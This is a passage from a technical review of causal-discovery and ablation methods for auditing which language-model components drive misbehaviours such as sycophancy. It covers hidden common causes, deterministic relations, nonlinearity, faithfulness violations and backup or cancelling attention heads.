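1. Split the prompts into two halves of 1,000, keeping prompts from the same template together.
2. On the first half, rank the latents by regression and by attribution, and take the top 50 new names from each list. Choose the score and the type of ablation here too.
3. On the same half, ablate random latents with similar activation levels, and set a minimum effect c that few of them exceed.
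4. On the second half, ablate each of the 100 candidates on every prompt and record the change in the score.
5. Test whether each average change is larger than c, and correct for all 100 tests, including the failures.

The fourth step takes about 100,000 passes instead of two million. The two rankings complement each other because attribution can miss a saturated component that regression finds, while common causes can confound regression. Guo and colleagues found that latents chosen by attribution often have larger effects.

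The minimum effect matters because nearly every component in a neural network has some effect on the output. If the auditor tests against an effect of exactly zero, almost every latent will be statistically significant given enough prompts. Few of those discoveries would be false, but the list would include too many latents to narrow down the cause of the misbehaviour.

For example, suppose the changes have a standard deviation of 1 and c is 0.05. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.032. A latent with an average effect of 0.14 has a z of 4.4 when tested against zero but only 2.8 when tested against c. At an FDR of 10%, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure requires a z of about 3.7 to select a single latent out of 100, so this latent would pass the first test and fail the second. A latent with an average effect of 0.20 has a z of 4.7 against c and passes both.

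The error limit holds even if the regression in the first half is wrong. If the linear model is false or there is a hidden common cause, the shortlist may include inert latents and omit real causes, but an inert latent still won't pass the second test more often than expected by chance. The limit therefore covers the latents that the auditor names, but not those that the screen missed. If the auditor tries a second type of ablation or another judge on the second half, the correction must include those tests too.

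Parts of this design are already in use. Huang separates selection from testing, and Khera corrects for multiple testing across interventions on individual latents. But no published study appears to have applied the whole design to a misbehaviour.

The auditor should also ablate the surviving latents together on held-out prompts, because their effects don't simply add up. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* that intervening on two components at once often changed a model's gender bias by more or less than the sum of the separate changes. When they ranked heads in Llama-3.2-1B by individual effect, the combined effect was 0.450 for the top 10% but only 0.366 for the top 40%.

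Searching for the best combination can be slow. In GPT-2 medium, adding one head at a time and retesting took nearly six hours, while ranking heads individually took under three minutes. A gradient-based search took about a minute and a half and found sets almost as effective as those from the slow method. This search could replace the individual rankings in the first half of the design, but the auditor would then have to test each set as a whole and could not claim that every component in the set matters.

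## How nonlinearity, hidden causes and missing noise break the method

Interventions can expose a false cause that passed the statistical screen. An auditor who analyses only the records, without intervening, has to rely on the tests' assumptions that there are no hidden common causes, every variable has separate noise, effects are linear and rows are independent. Language models violate all four assumptions. Some violations add false causes to the list and others remove true ones. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't fix either kind of error.

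Researchers rarely state such assumptions explicitly. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten hand-picked interpretability papers. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed them in part. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but its coders read only titles and abstracts, so it adds little evidence.

### Hidden common causes

Suppose a property of the prompt, P, drives both a component C and the behaviour score Y, while C itself does nothing:

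- C = P + E₁
- Y = P + E₂

P could be how obscure the user's question is. If P and both noise terms are independent with variance 1, C and Y each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so regressing Y on C gives a slope of 0.5. With 1,000 rows, the standard error is √(1.5 / (1,000 × 2)) = 0.027, so the t-value is about 18 and the p-value is below 10⁻⁶⁰.

No correction for multiple tests removes this discovery, because the association is real and more rows only strengthen the evidence for it. Even with two million latents, Holm's method at the 5% level counts any p-value below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ as a discovery. Knockoffs don't remove it either. C carries information about Y that no other recorded component does, so it is not null under the knockoff definition.

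Ancestor regression can make the same mistake, because its guarantee requires independent noise terms and P enters both equations. If P is uniform and the other noises are Gaussian, E[CY³] is 4.8 and E[Y⁴] is 10.8. The coefficient of C is then (2 × 4.8 − 10.8)/3 = −0.4, when it should be zero. The example is symmetric, so Y also appears to be an ancestor of C:

| Distribution of P | t-value of C in ordinary regression | Coefficient for "C is upstream of Y" | Coefficient for "Y is upstream of C" |
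|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 18 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Gaussian | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The two false claims in the first row form a loop, which the misfit test can detect. The test needs a lot of data to do so, since z is only about 2.7 with 1,000 rows of data. In the second row, ancestor regression correctly reports nothing, but it also gives no warning that the result from ordinary regression is false.

A hidden cause can also mask a true effect. If C lowered the score with a weight of −0.5, the bias of +0.5 would cancel it and the regression slope would be zero.

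Graph learners are also vulnerable to hidden common causes. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that the PC algorithm loses its guarantee when such causes exist. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for them but returns a graph with some directions undecided. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) shows that a hidden cause can make PC return a wrong graph with no visible conflict or ambiguity, so the auditor can't rely on contradictions in the output to reveal the problem.

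Interpretability researchers have seen a version of this problem with probes, classifiers trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an accurate probe may track a correlated property, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech. Later layers may also never use the information the probe detects. The latent for cryptographic keys that Moghadasi and Ghaderi found in GPT-2 looks like an example, since it predicted failure well but removing it didn't help.

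Ablating C would show that it does nothing. But interventions are less reliable when the auditor has searched for the direction to intervene on. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes searches that combine a direction that separates the inputs with one that steers the output. Swapping activations along the combined direction then changes the answer as a real mechanism would, even though the two directions are causally unrelated when the model runs normally. This should be less of a problem for components that the auditor chose in advance.

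### Recording or removing the common cause

The simplest remedy is to record P, because regressing Y on both C and P gives C a weight of zero. But an auditor can only record the properties they think of.

Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, remove the influence of some hidden causes without measuring them. They label each row with the dataset it came from. In a linear analysis, this is equivalent to subtracting each column's average within a dataset from that column's values, which removes the influence of anything constant within the dataset. If an auditor built the prompts from 50 templates, labelling each prompt with its template would remove the influence of the template's wording and topic.

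Subtracting each template's average wouldn't remove the influence of a property that varies between prompts from the same template. Labelling each prompt separately and subtracting its average would, if the auditor had several completions of each prompt. But activations recorded before the answer are identical across those completions, so the subtraction would set their columns to zero. The method also can't remove the influence of an unrecorded component that varies within a prompt.

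Recording every available latent still leaves some of the model's features unmeasured. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the latents in a larger sparse autoencoder were absent from a smaller one for the same model. Any feature missing from the chosen autoencoder can act as a hidden common cause of the latents it contains.

### When a component has no noise of its own

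The prompt is the only source of variation in a forward pass, as Asiaee points out, so a component's "noise" is the part of the computation that the auditor didn't record. If the table is small, the unrecorded parts are likely to affect several columns at once and become hidden common causes. Recording more creates the opposite problem, because a component has no noise left once the table includes everything that feeds it.

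Schultheiss and Bühlmann require every noise term to have a variance above zero. Suppose the late component in the earlier sycophancy example has no noise and is exactly 0.8 times the early one. The true weights on the score are 0.3 for the early component and 0.5 for the late one, but weights of 0.7 and 0, or 0 and 0.875, fit every record equally well, so regression cannot identify the true weights.

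If the late component has only a little noise of its own, the auditor needs many rows to detect its effect on the score. With 1,000 rows and a noise variance of 1 in both the late component and the score, the late component's weight has a z of about 16. If the late component's noise variance falls to 0.01, z drops to 1.6 and the auditor misses a true cause.

Near-copies do occur in language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced a prompt about capital cities with a separate dictionary of latents for each layer, and reports a path of length seven made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) describes the same difficulty with neighbouring points on a climate grid, where faithfulness can fail among the points but still hold between groups of them. An auditor could likewise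 test a chain of near-copies as one group, but the test would not show which member matters.

The PC algorithm makes a worse error than missing a weight. In the chain X → Y → Z, with Y = 2X and Z = Y + N, where X and N each have a variance of 1, Z has a correlation of 0.89 with both X and Y.

1. Hold X fixed. Y is then constant, so it can't vary with Z, and the algorithm deletes the true edge Y–Z.
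2. Hold Y fixed. X now says nothing further about Z, so the algorithm deletes X–Z.

The result leaves Z unconnected. Günther and colleagues use this chain to show that PC fails under determinism. It fails for any function Y = f(X), however much data there is. The usual formula for partial correlation divides zero by zero in the first step, so real software may behave unpredictably.

*On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, V₃ = V₁ + V₂. Fixing V₁ and V₂ also fixes V₃, so V₃ looks irrelevant to everything it affects. Language models compute such sums constantly, because the residual stream after a block equals the stream before it plus the block's output. If an auditor reads all three along the same direction, the table will contain an exact sum.

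### Methods that allow missing noise

Li, Dai and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search for the best-scoring graph can find the true graph, up to Markov equivalence, in cases where PC fails. It does so if no other equivalence class explains the independences with as few arrows. To save time, their algorithm first finds the variables that are determined by others, runs a faster search on all the variables, and then searches exhaustively only among the determined variables and their neighbours.

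The condition fails in the chain above. The graph Y ← X → Z also has two arrows and fits the data, because Y and Z are independent once X is fixed, so the search can't determine whether Z depends on X or on Y. In a table that covers most of a network's computation, nearly every variable would belong to the exhaustive part of the search, which is feasible only for small graphs. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

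Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, allow both problems at once. They write the model as

X = AX + BS

where S is a list of independent sources and B says which sources enter which variable directly. A source that enters two variables is a hidden common cause. A variable with no source of its own can be an exact function of the others. This describes a language model better than the usual setup does, because a few properties of the prompt can drive many components.

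Yang and colleagues require each effect to contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks, instead of requiring separate noise for every variable. For example, let x₁ = s₁ + s₃, x₂ = s₂ + s₃ and x₃ = x₁ + x₂. The source s₃ is a hidden common cause of x₁ and x₂, and x₃ has no noise of its own, yet x₃ contains s₂, which x₁ lacks, and s₁, which x₂ lacks. The pair Y = 2X fails the requirement, and Yang and colleagues note that observation can't show which variable in such a pair is the cause, since X = Y/2 describes the records just as well.

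This method must separate the sources, typically with independent component analysis, which requires them to be non-Gaussian. It also requires every effect to be linear and sets further conditions on which variables share sources. An auditor has no obvious way to verify these conditions for the unknown properties of a prompt.

### What injected noise would add

An auditor who controls the model can supply the missing noise by adding a small random number to each component during the forward pass. If W is the number added to C in the hidden-cause example, then C = P + E₁ + W. P has no influence on W, so regressing the score on W gives a slope of zero on average. The auditor must use W as the predictor, because regressing on C would still give a slope of about 0.5.

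In the sycophancy example, the effect of noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would be hard to detect amid the variation between prompts. After 1,000 rows, the early component's total effect of 0.7 would have a z of only 1.7. But because the network is deterministic, the auditor can run the same prompt without the noise and subtract the two scores, which removes the prompt's contribution completely. Suppose the score changes by 0.02 when a run adds 0.1 to the early component and −0.1 to the late one, and by 0.12 when a run adds 0.1 to both. Only total effects of 0.7 for the early component and 0.5 for the late one produce both changes.

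These are interventions, so the method no longer saves the compute that it would by using undisturbed records. Adding very little noise reveals little more than attribution does, while adding more can produce activations that never normally occur in the model.

When each row of the data is a completion, sampling the model's answers at random already provides some noise. But every component that reads a sampled word receives the same disturbance, so sampling doesn't give each component its own noise.

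### Nonlinear effects

Suppose X affects Y through a cube, Y = X³ + E, where X and E are independent standard Gaussian variables. Ancestor regression with the cube as its function finds each variable upstream of the other:

| Claim | True? | Coefficient | Size of z with n rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is upstream of Y | yes | −2,314 | 0.30√n |
| Y is upstream of X | no | 0.86 | 2.45√n |

The false claim arises because X³ equals Y − E, so Y helps to predict X³ even after a linear adjustment for X. The z formulas apply to very large samples, because a few extreme rows dominate Y³ in smaller ones. The loop correctly triggers the misfit test. But the algorithm breaks a loop by dropping the weaker claim, which here is the true one, so an auditor who ignored the test's warning would be left with a reversed arrow.

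Knowing the layer order rules out the reversed arrow, but nonlinearity can still create false causes. Let A be a recorded component, let B = A³ + E′ be a component with no effect on the score, and let the score be Y = A³ + E. Regressing Y on A and B gives B a weight of 0.86, with a t-value of about 53 at 1,000 rows, even though the regression includes the common cause, A. This happens because a linear adjustment for A removes only part of A³. Adding a column for A³ would bring B's weight to zero, but the auditor would have to know to add it.

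Nonlinearity can also hide true causes. If Y = A² + E and A is distributed symmetrically around zero, the slope of Y on A is zero.

### Gates, normalisation and zeros

A gate is a component that controls whether another one has an effect. Suppose A and B are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the score is their product. The score is independent of A alone and of B alone, so PC deletes both edges to the score at its first step, and linear regression gives A and B weights of zero. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists such connections among the ways that methods based on pairwise dependence can miss a true edge.

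Real gates are rarely so symmetrical, and regression then finds part of the effect. If G is 1 on 10% of prompts and 0 on the rest, A has a mean of zero and is independent of G, and the score is G × A plus noise, then regression gives A a weight of 0.1. A's effect is 1 when the gate is open and 0 otherwise. G gets a weight of zero, even though it determines whether A has any effect.

An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying activity at that token with activity at the current one, then uses the scores to weight what it copies. An auditor can add products of components to the regression, but must then test every pair of components separately.

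Normalisation links otherwise unrelated components. If the stream consisted of two numbers, 3 and 4, dividing by its length, 5, would turn the 3 into 0.6. Removing the 4 first would turn the 3 into 1 instead. In a real stream with thousands of numbers, removing a component that accounts for 1% of the squared length raises the others by only about 0.5%. These effects are real but too general to explain much about a misbehaviour, and a minimum effect size should exclude most of them.

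Latents cause trouble because they are almost always zero. In the largest dictionaries that Ameisen and colleagues trained, an average of 88 of 10 million latents were active per token in a small test model, and 235 of 30 million in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average latent is active on fewer than one in 100,000 tokens. In a table with one token from each of 3,000 prompts, most latents' columns would be all zeros unless the prompts concerned those latents' topics, so the auditor would miss any causes among them.

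The switch from zero to active is also nonlinear. Suppose a latent equals X − 1 when a standard Gaussian X exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. Ancestor regression would wrongly report the latent as upstream of X, with a z of 0.54√n, or about 17 at 1,000 rows. The misfit test will therefore probably reject almost any large table of latents. A rejection can't show which forward claims are wrong, or whether a hidden cause or a harmless threshold produced it.

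### Dependent rows

If the rows are tokens, dependence between them makes the p-values too small. Suppose each conversation supplies 1,000 tokens, and any two tokens from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3 in an inert component's activity and 0.3 in the score's noise. The true variance of the estimated slope is then larger than the standard formula assumes by a factor of

1 + 999 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 91

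The standard error is too small by a factor of about 9.5. At the 5% level, the component would look significant in about 84% of audits. Correcting for multiple tests can't make such p-values valid.

This dependence doesn't shift the average slope, as a hidden common cause would. If there are many conversations, the auditor can keep all the tokens and compute standard errors that treat each conversation as a single unit. Subtracting each conversation's average also helps if the dependence comes from something constant throughout the conversation, such as its topic, but dependence between neighbouring tokens would remain.

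### Where linearity holds by construction

For a single prompt, researchers can rewrite much of a language model's computation so that it is exactly linear. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) did this by combining the copying part of attention with transcoders. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce a neuron block's output from the block's input.

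Ameisen and colleagues developed the idea into attribution graphs. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and write to the outputs of that layer's neuron block and all later ones. Replacing the neuron blocks outright gave the same most likely next token as the original in about half of the test cases. To match the original exactly on one prompt, they then made three changes:

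- They froze the attention patterns, so each head copies from the same tokens in the same proportions as before.
- They froze the numbers by which normalisation divides.
- They added an error term wherever the transcoder's output differed from the original's.

Each latent's input, before its threshold, is now a sum over earlier nodes s:

h_t = Σ_s a_s w_st

where a_s is the activity of node s and w_st is its weight on latent t. If two latents with activities of 2 and 1 feed a third with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, they contribute 0.8 and 0.3, for a total of 1.1. To measure influence along all paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the sizes of these contributions, scale each node's inputs to add up to 1, and sum the series A + A² + A³ + …. This is the same calculation that gives total effects in a linear SEM, except that the signs are gone.

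The weights are computed from the frozen model and the transcoder, not estimated by regression, so they have no sampling error, don't require noise, and aren't biased by correlated columns. P-values don't apply, because any error comes from how imperfectly the rewritten model represents the original.

The biggest loss is the explanation of why attention heads attend where they do. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model copied the "B" from the prompt, but not how it identified the right option. Sycophancy may depend on exactly this step. A graph with frozen attention would show the late heads that Chen and colleagues found in Llama copying the suggested answer, but not why the user's opinion directed them to it.

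Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) partly filled this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by splitting each attention score into products of one latent at the current token and one at the earlier token. In the multiple-choice example, the products involved latents for "correct answer", and steering those latents changed the model's choice. But to follow individual heads, they switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so effects through the neuron blocks were no longer linear. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head did not attend to other tokens. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* offers another way to trace why heads attend where they do, using one forward pass and no replacement model.

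The error terms are hidden causes, because they feed into the graph but nothing in the graph explains them. The transcoders' reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small test model and 21.7% for Haiku. When Haiku refused a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive latents by default. Ameisen and colleagues found that latents for known entities suppress "can't answer" latents, so explaining a made-up answer may require explaining why a latent was inactive. An auditor would face the same difficulty if a model endorsed a false belief because a latent that usually prevents this was inactive.

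Finally, a rewritten model that exactly matches the original on one prompt may not match it after an edit. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. Influence in the graphs was still a useful guide to the original model, since one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first.

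The frozen attention patterns and active latents change with the prompt, so a graph for one bad answer doesn't show what drives the misbehaviour in general. An auditor could average each latent's influence over graphs for many prompts, then ablate the most influential ones in the original model.

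## How backup and cancelling components break faithfulness

Ablation rules out many false causes, but it can also wrongly rule out a component that affects the misbehaviour if a second component offsets that effect. This offsetting also violates faithfulness, so methods that look for dependence in the records can miss the same component.

### A cancelled effect

Let P be a primary component, B a later component that opposes it, and Y the behaviour score:

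- P = E_P
- B = −0.8P + E_B
- Y = P + 1.25B + E

Every noise term has a variance of 1. P's direct effect on the score is 1 and its effect through B is −0.8 × 1.25 = −1, so its total effect is zero. Substituting the second equation into the third gives Y = 1.25E_B + E, which doesn't contain P, so P and the score are independent even though an arrow joins them.

If E_B is uniform and the other noise terms are Gaussian, the methods from earlier sections disagree about P:

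| Method | Result for P with n rows |
|---|---|
| correlation with the score | 0 |
| ablating P alone | no change in the score |
| PC algorithm | no arrow from P to the score |
| regressing the score on P and B | weight of 1, z about 0.78√n |
| ancestor regression with the cube | coefficient of −1.875, size of z about 0.16√n |

As in the earlier four-variable example, the PC algorithm also reverses the arrow from B to the score, and m-conservative PC still misses the one from P.

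Regression on both components works because holding B fixed leaves only the direct route. For ancestor regression, the earlier formula gives P a coefficient of 1.5625κ_B − κ_Y, which is −1.875 because the excess kurtoses of E_B and E are −1.2 and 0. Ancestor regression needs about 25 times as many rows as ordinary regression, and it could not detect P's effect if E_B and E were both Gaussian.

Both regressions work only if the table includes B and B has some noise of its own. If the auditor didn't record B, the remaining columns contain nothing that links P to the score.

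### Self-repair in language models

Interpretability researchers met a similar problem in GPT-2 small's recipient-naming task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three attention heads called name movers help to write "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped these heads in 2023 and found others, which they called backup name movers, that compensate when the name movers are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the eight known backups as well has an effect 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

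In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that deleting one layer can make later layers compensate, which they called the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda concluded in 2024 that this self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same zero effect when ablated. An auditor who works only from records of the intact model could not tell the two apart by regression, so it matters whether a backup is already active in that model.

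Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is usually opposition that was there all along. They gave four models true and false versions of the same statements and found the one or two neurons that carried just over half of each model's verdict. They then changed those neurons' signal in steps, from its normal level (λ = 1) through neutral (0) to the level for the opposite statement (−1). At each step they measured how much a later neuron or other direction contributed to the verdict, and fitted

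contribution = own + γλ

A negative γ means that the later direction opposes the signal. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope that differed from zero with the FDR controlled at 5%. Of those 68, 52 opposed the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. Lines fitted at three levels predicted the results at levels in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that switched on only when the signal was nearly gone would have produced a flat stretch and then a jump. The share of counterweights may differ among other directions, because Ahmad and colleagues picked directions whose output weights favoured words for truth or falsity.

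The linear example shows how a component that always partly cancels another can look like a backup. In a record with P = 2, E_B = 1 and E = 0, B is −0.6 and contributes −0.75 to a score of 1.25. Setting P to zero raises B to 1 under the same equation. B's contribution changes from −0.75 to +1.25, and the score remains 1.25.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found a backup head in GPT-2 small whose contribution went from −0.36 to +0.24 when they ablated the name movers. Another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated, so they don't seem to be standing in for them. These comparisons use only two states of the model, so they can't show whether a head's effect changes linearly or abruptly between them.

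The amount of repair also depends on the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that retrieve the right name until the direct loss was 0.5 logits. Pythia-410M recovered the whole loss, while Pythia-12B still lost about 0.38 logits. Most of the smaller model's recovery came from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to give. When the retrieval heads stop promoting that name, these heads lower it less. Their normal suppression equalled about 25% of the logit difference in the 410M model and 5% in the 12B model. Larger models may therefore contain less of this cancellation, though the evidence comes from one task and two families of fairly old models.

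Steady opposition helps the statistical approach. Ordinary prompts already vary the primary signal over the range that Ahmad and colleagues tested, so the opposition should show up in the records.

### Heads that write and heads that cancel

Opposing components can also act side by side. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied heads that carry information about a task the model must infer from examples in its prompt. Each prompt showed four labelled pairs of numbers, and the model had to label a fifth by the same hidden rule. Wang tested heads individually on 200 pairs of prompts and corrected the results with Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%. Heads with large enough effects were sorted into writers, which support the right label, and cancellers, which oppose it.

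On 500 new prompts, the groups behaved as predicted in all six combinations of three Pythia models and two types of rule. Cancellation was clearest in Pythia-410M on one of the two rule types. Removing its eight writers lowered the log-probability difference between the right and wrong labels by 0.25, removing its six cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing all 14 left it almost unchanged. In the other five combinations, the writers were stronger than the cancellers, so removing both groups still lowered the difference.

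Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in every setting. Before the removal, the models scored only 55% to 61% on a two-way choice, so the cancellers may matter less in a model that does the task well.

This problem differs from the one P poses. Each group has a clear effect when ablated alone, so testing heads separately can find them. An auditor who tested all 14 heads as one unit would wrongly conclude that they don't matter. A variable that feeds both groups, such as the labels in the prompt, could violate faithfulness because its influence through the writers could cancel its influence through the cancellers.

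The heads' roles also change with the task. When Wang tested Pythia-410M on antonyms, removing the heads that had acted as cancellers in one of the rule tasks lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56. Heads that oppose correct answers in the auditor's prompts could therefore be needed for other tasks.

### Pinning the components that compensate

The auditor can stop B from hiding P's effect by holding B at its original value while changing P. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) builds a scoring method on this idea, which comes from a puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, the bottle would still break, because Billy's rock would hit it. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, it breaks only if Suzy throws.

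Let a be the original prompt and a′ an alternative one. The method patches a set of components M with their values from a′ and pins some later components W, called witnesses, to their values from a. The effect is

Y(a) − Y(a, M from a′, W from a)

where Y is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Since nobody knows in advance which witnesses matter, the method averages this effect over many random choices of M and W.

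In the linear example, changing P from 2 to 0 has no effect when B is free and lowers the score by 2 when B is pinned. Pinning B half the time gives an average drop of 1. This average depends on how often the method pins each component, so it is better for ranking components than for estimating the effect of any single intervention.

On GPT-2's recipient-naming task, the pinning reverses the ranking:

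| Heads | Effect when scored alone | Effect averaged over witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| backups | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Scoring every possible set would take far too many passes, so a learning algorithm called JuntaLearner searches for the sets with the largest effects. It gives each head an adjustable number that controls how likely the head is to be chosen. At each step, it

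1. draws several sets of k heads, with random noise added to the numbers so that the sets vary
2. patches each set and measures the effect, with or without witnesses
3. uses gradients to raise the numbers of heads that increase the effect.

The set size k shrinks during training, for example from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 in GPT-2 small. Large sets include a primary head and its backup together, and the later, smaller sets help separate them. The final ranking is based on the sum of each head's gradients over the whole run, with each step's influence limited.

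*Slaying the Hydra* compares rankings on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below average over different numbers of top-ranked heads, with more weight on small sets and a maximum of 1:

| Ranking method | Damage when removed | Behaviour kept by these heads alone | Damage minus harm to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
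| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| attribution (EAP) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely better than patching heads individually. The first row is probably too favourable, because it takes the best of dozens of settings for each task and measure. JuntaLearner's clearer gain is speed on the largest model, where training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, exact patching was faster.

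These results provide little support for pinning in particular, because the standard setting for all three models pins nothing. Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it made the damage more specific to the task but worsened the other two scores. Shrinking the set size helped on every model, so most of the benefit seems to come from testing heads in groups. The ranking also has no limit on false claims.

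Gong and colleagues use a more direct method when the primary heads are already known. They remove those heads, then rank every other head by how much its own ablation effect grows. Their method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

### How common near-cancellation is

Exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence if weights were random, but with finite data near-cancellation defeats the same tests. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, therefore studied a stricter condition, λ-strong faithfulness. Whenever the graph implies a dependence between two variables, with any set of others held fixed, the correlation must be larger than λ in size. (This λ has nothing to do with the signal level above.)

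They generated random linear models with ten variables, an average of two neighbours per variable and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The condition failed in nearly all the models for λ = 0.1, in about 90% for λ = 0.01 and in about 70% for λ = 0.001. Detecting a single correlation of 0.01 at the 5% level takes roughly 38,000 records, so for most of these models a realistic dataset would be too small to detect every dependence.

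Some failures come from weak arrows instead of cancellation. In a tree, where only one route joins any two variables, the probability of failure is at least

1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1)

for p variables. With 300 variables and λ = 0.01, this is already 95%. Uhler and colleagues separated the two causes by excluding small weights. That helped a lot in trees, but hardly at all in graphs with many parallel routes, where strong effects can still cancel. A language model's components are much more like the second kind of graph.

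These simulations can't show whether training makes cancellation more or less common than it is with random weights. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) point out in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* that evolved and engineered systems often contain compensating routes because these routes make the system stable. Copy suppression looks like an example of such a route in a trained network.

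Near-violations of faithfulness also limit methods that use neural networks to learn causal graphs. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) made the task as easy as they could. They generated 90 datasets from five-variable graphs, fitted networks of the same type that produced the data, and scored every possible graph instead of searching. With 250 records they recovered 26 of the 90 graphs, up to Markov equivalence. With 2,500 they recovered 34, and with 8,000 only 35. The datasets that needed all 8,000 records were those whose weakest dependences were close to zero.

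Uhler and colleagues note that faithfulness doesn't matter when the order of the variables is known. A small weight is still hard to detect, but two large weights can't mask each other as long as both components are in the table.

### Learning the graph from interventions alone

Mazaheri and colleagues show that interventions can recover a graph even when effects cancel. They use hard interventions, which set a variable regardless of its usual causes, as ablation does. Instead of faithfulness, they make the weaker assumption that a hard intervention on A always changes the distribution of A's most immediate children. A child is most immediate if the arrow from A is the only route between them. The assumption also covers children that become most immediate once other interventions have blocked the remaining routes.

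Their algorithm has two stages, which the linear example illustrates:

1. Intervene on each variable separately and note what changes. P changes B, and B changes the score. P doesn't change the score, but the algorithm chains the two results together and provisionally adds an arrow from P to the score.
2. For each provisional arrow, hold the target's other possible parents fixed and intervene on the source. If the target doesn't change, delete the arrow. Here, changing P while holding B fixed does move the score, so the arrow stays.

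In a linear model with noise variances of 1, strong faithfulness holds at a threshold of λ exactly when every arrow's weight has an absolute value of at least λ. With ten arrows and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance of a violation at λ = 0.01 is about 10%. Uhler and colleagues' ten-variable graphs also averaged ten arrows, and about 90% of them violated strong faithfulness at the same λ.

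In simulations with ten variables, about 25 arrows and built-in cancellation, methods that used independence tests made about 15 to 19 errors per graph. The new method recovered most of the structure, but it did worse when the interventions shifted variables by only about one standard deviation of the noise.

An auditor can make hard interventions on a language model far more easily than a biologist can on a cell. But for 300 components, the second stage may need up to 44,850 comparisons, each over many prompts. In a dense network, each comparison may also require holding hundreds of components fixed at once, which makes unrealistic activations more likely. The proof assumes no hidden common causes. It also fails in the example if the auditor can't set B, because no available intervention on P would then change the score.

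### Does a cancelled component count as a driver?

P is an ancestor of the score by definition, since an arrow leads from one to the other. Whether it belongs on a list of drivers depends on what the auditor wants to do with the list. For the record with P = 2 and E_B = 1, setting components to zero gives:

| Set to zero | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 1.25 |
| P | 1.25 |
| B | 2 |
| both | 0 |

If engineers are going to disable just one component, disabling P won't help. But leaving P off the list is risky, because B is the only component that ablation identifies, and disabling B alone makes this answer worse. Further training that weakened B would also make P's influence visible. The safest choice is to list P separately, as a component that matters only if B changes.

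A component with a backup has a stronger case for being called a driver of the existing misbehaviour than one whose effect is cancelled. Suzy's rock did break the bottle, whereas P's influence never reaches the score. Pinning reveals an effect in both cases, so it can't separate them, but inserting the component into a run where the behaviour is absent can. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that removing one name mover from a normal run subtracted only 0.294 logits, but inserting it into a run on a prompt with no repeated name added 2.575. For P, both numbers would be zero, because B would cancel the change either way.

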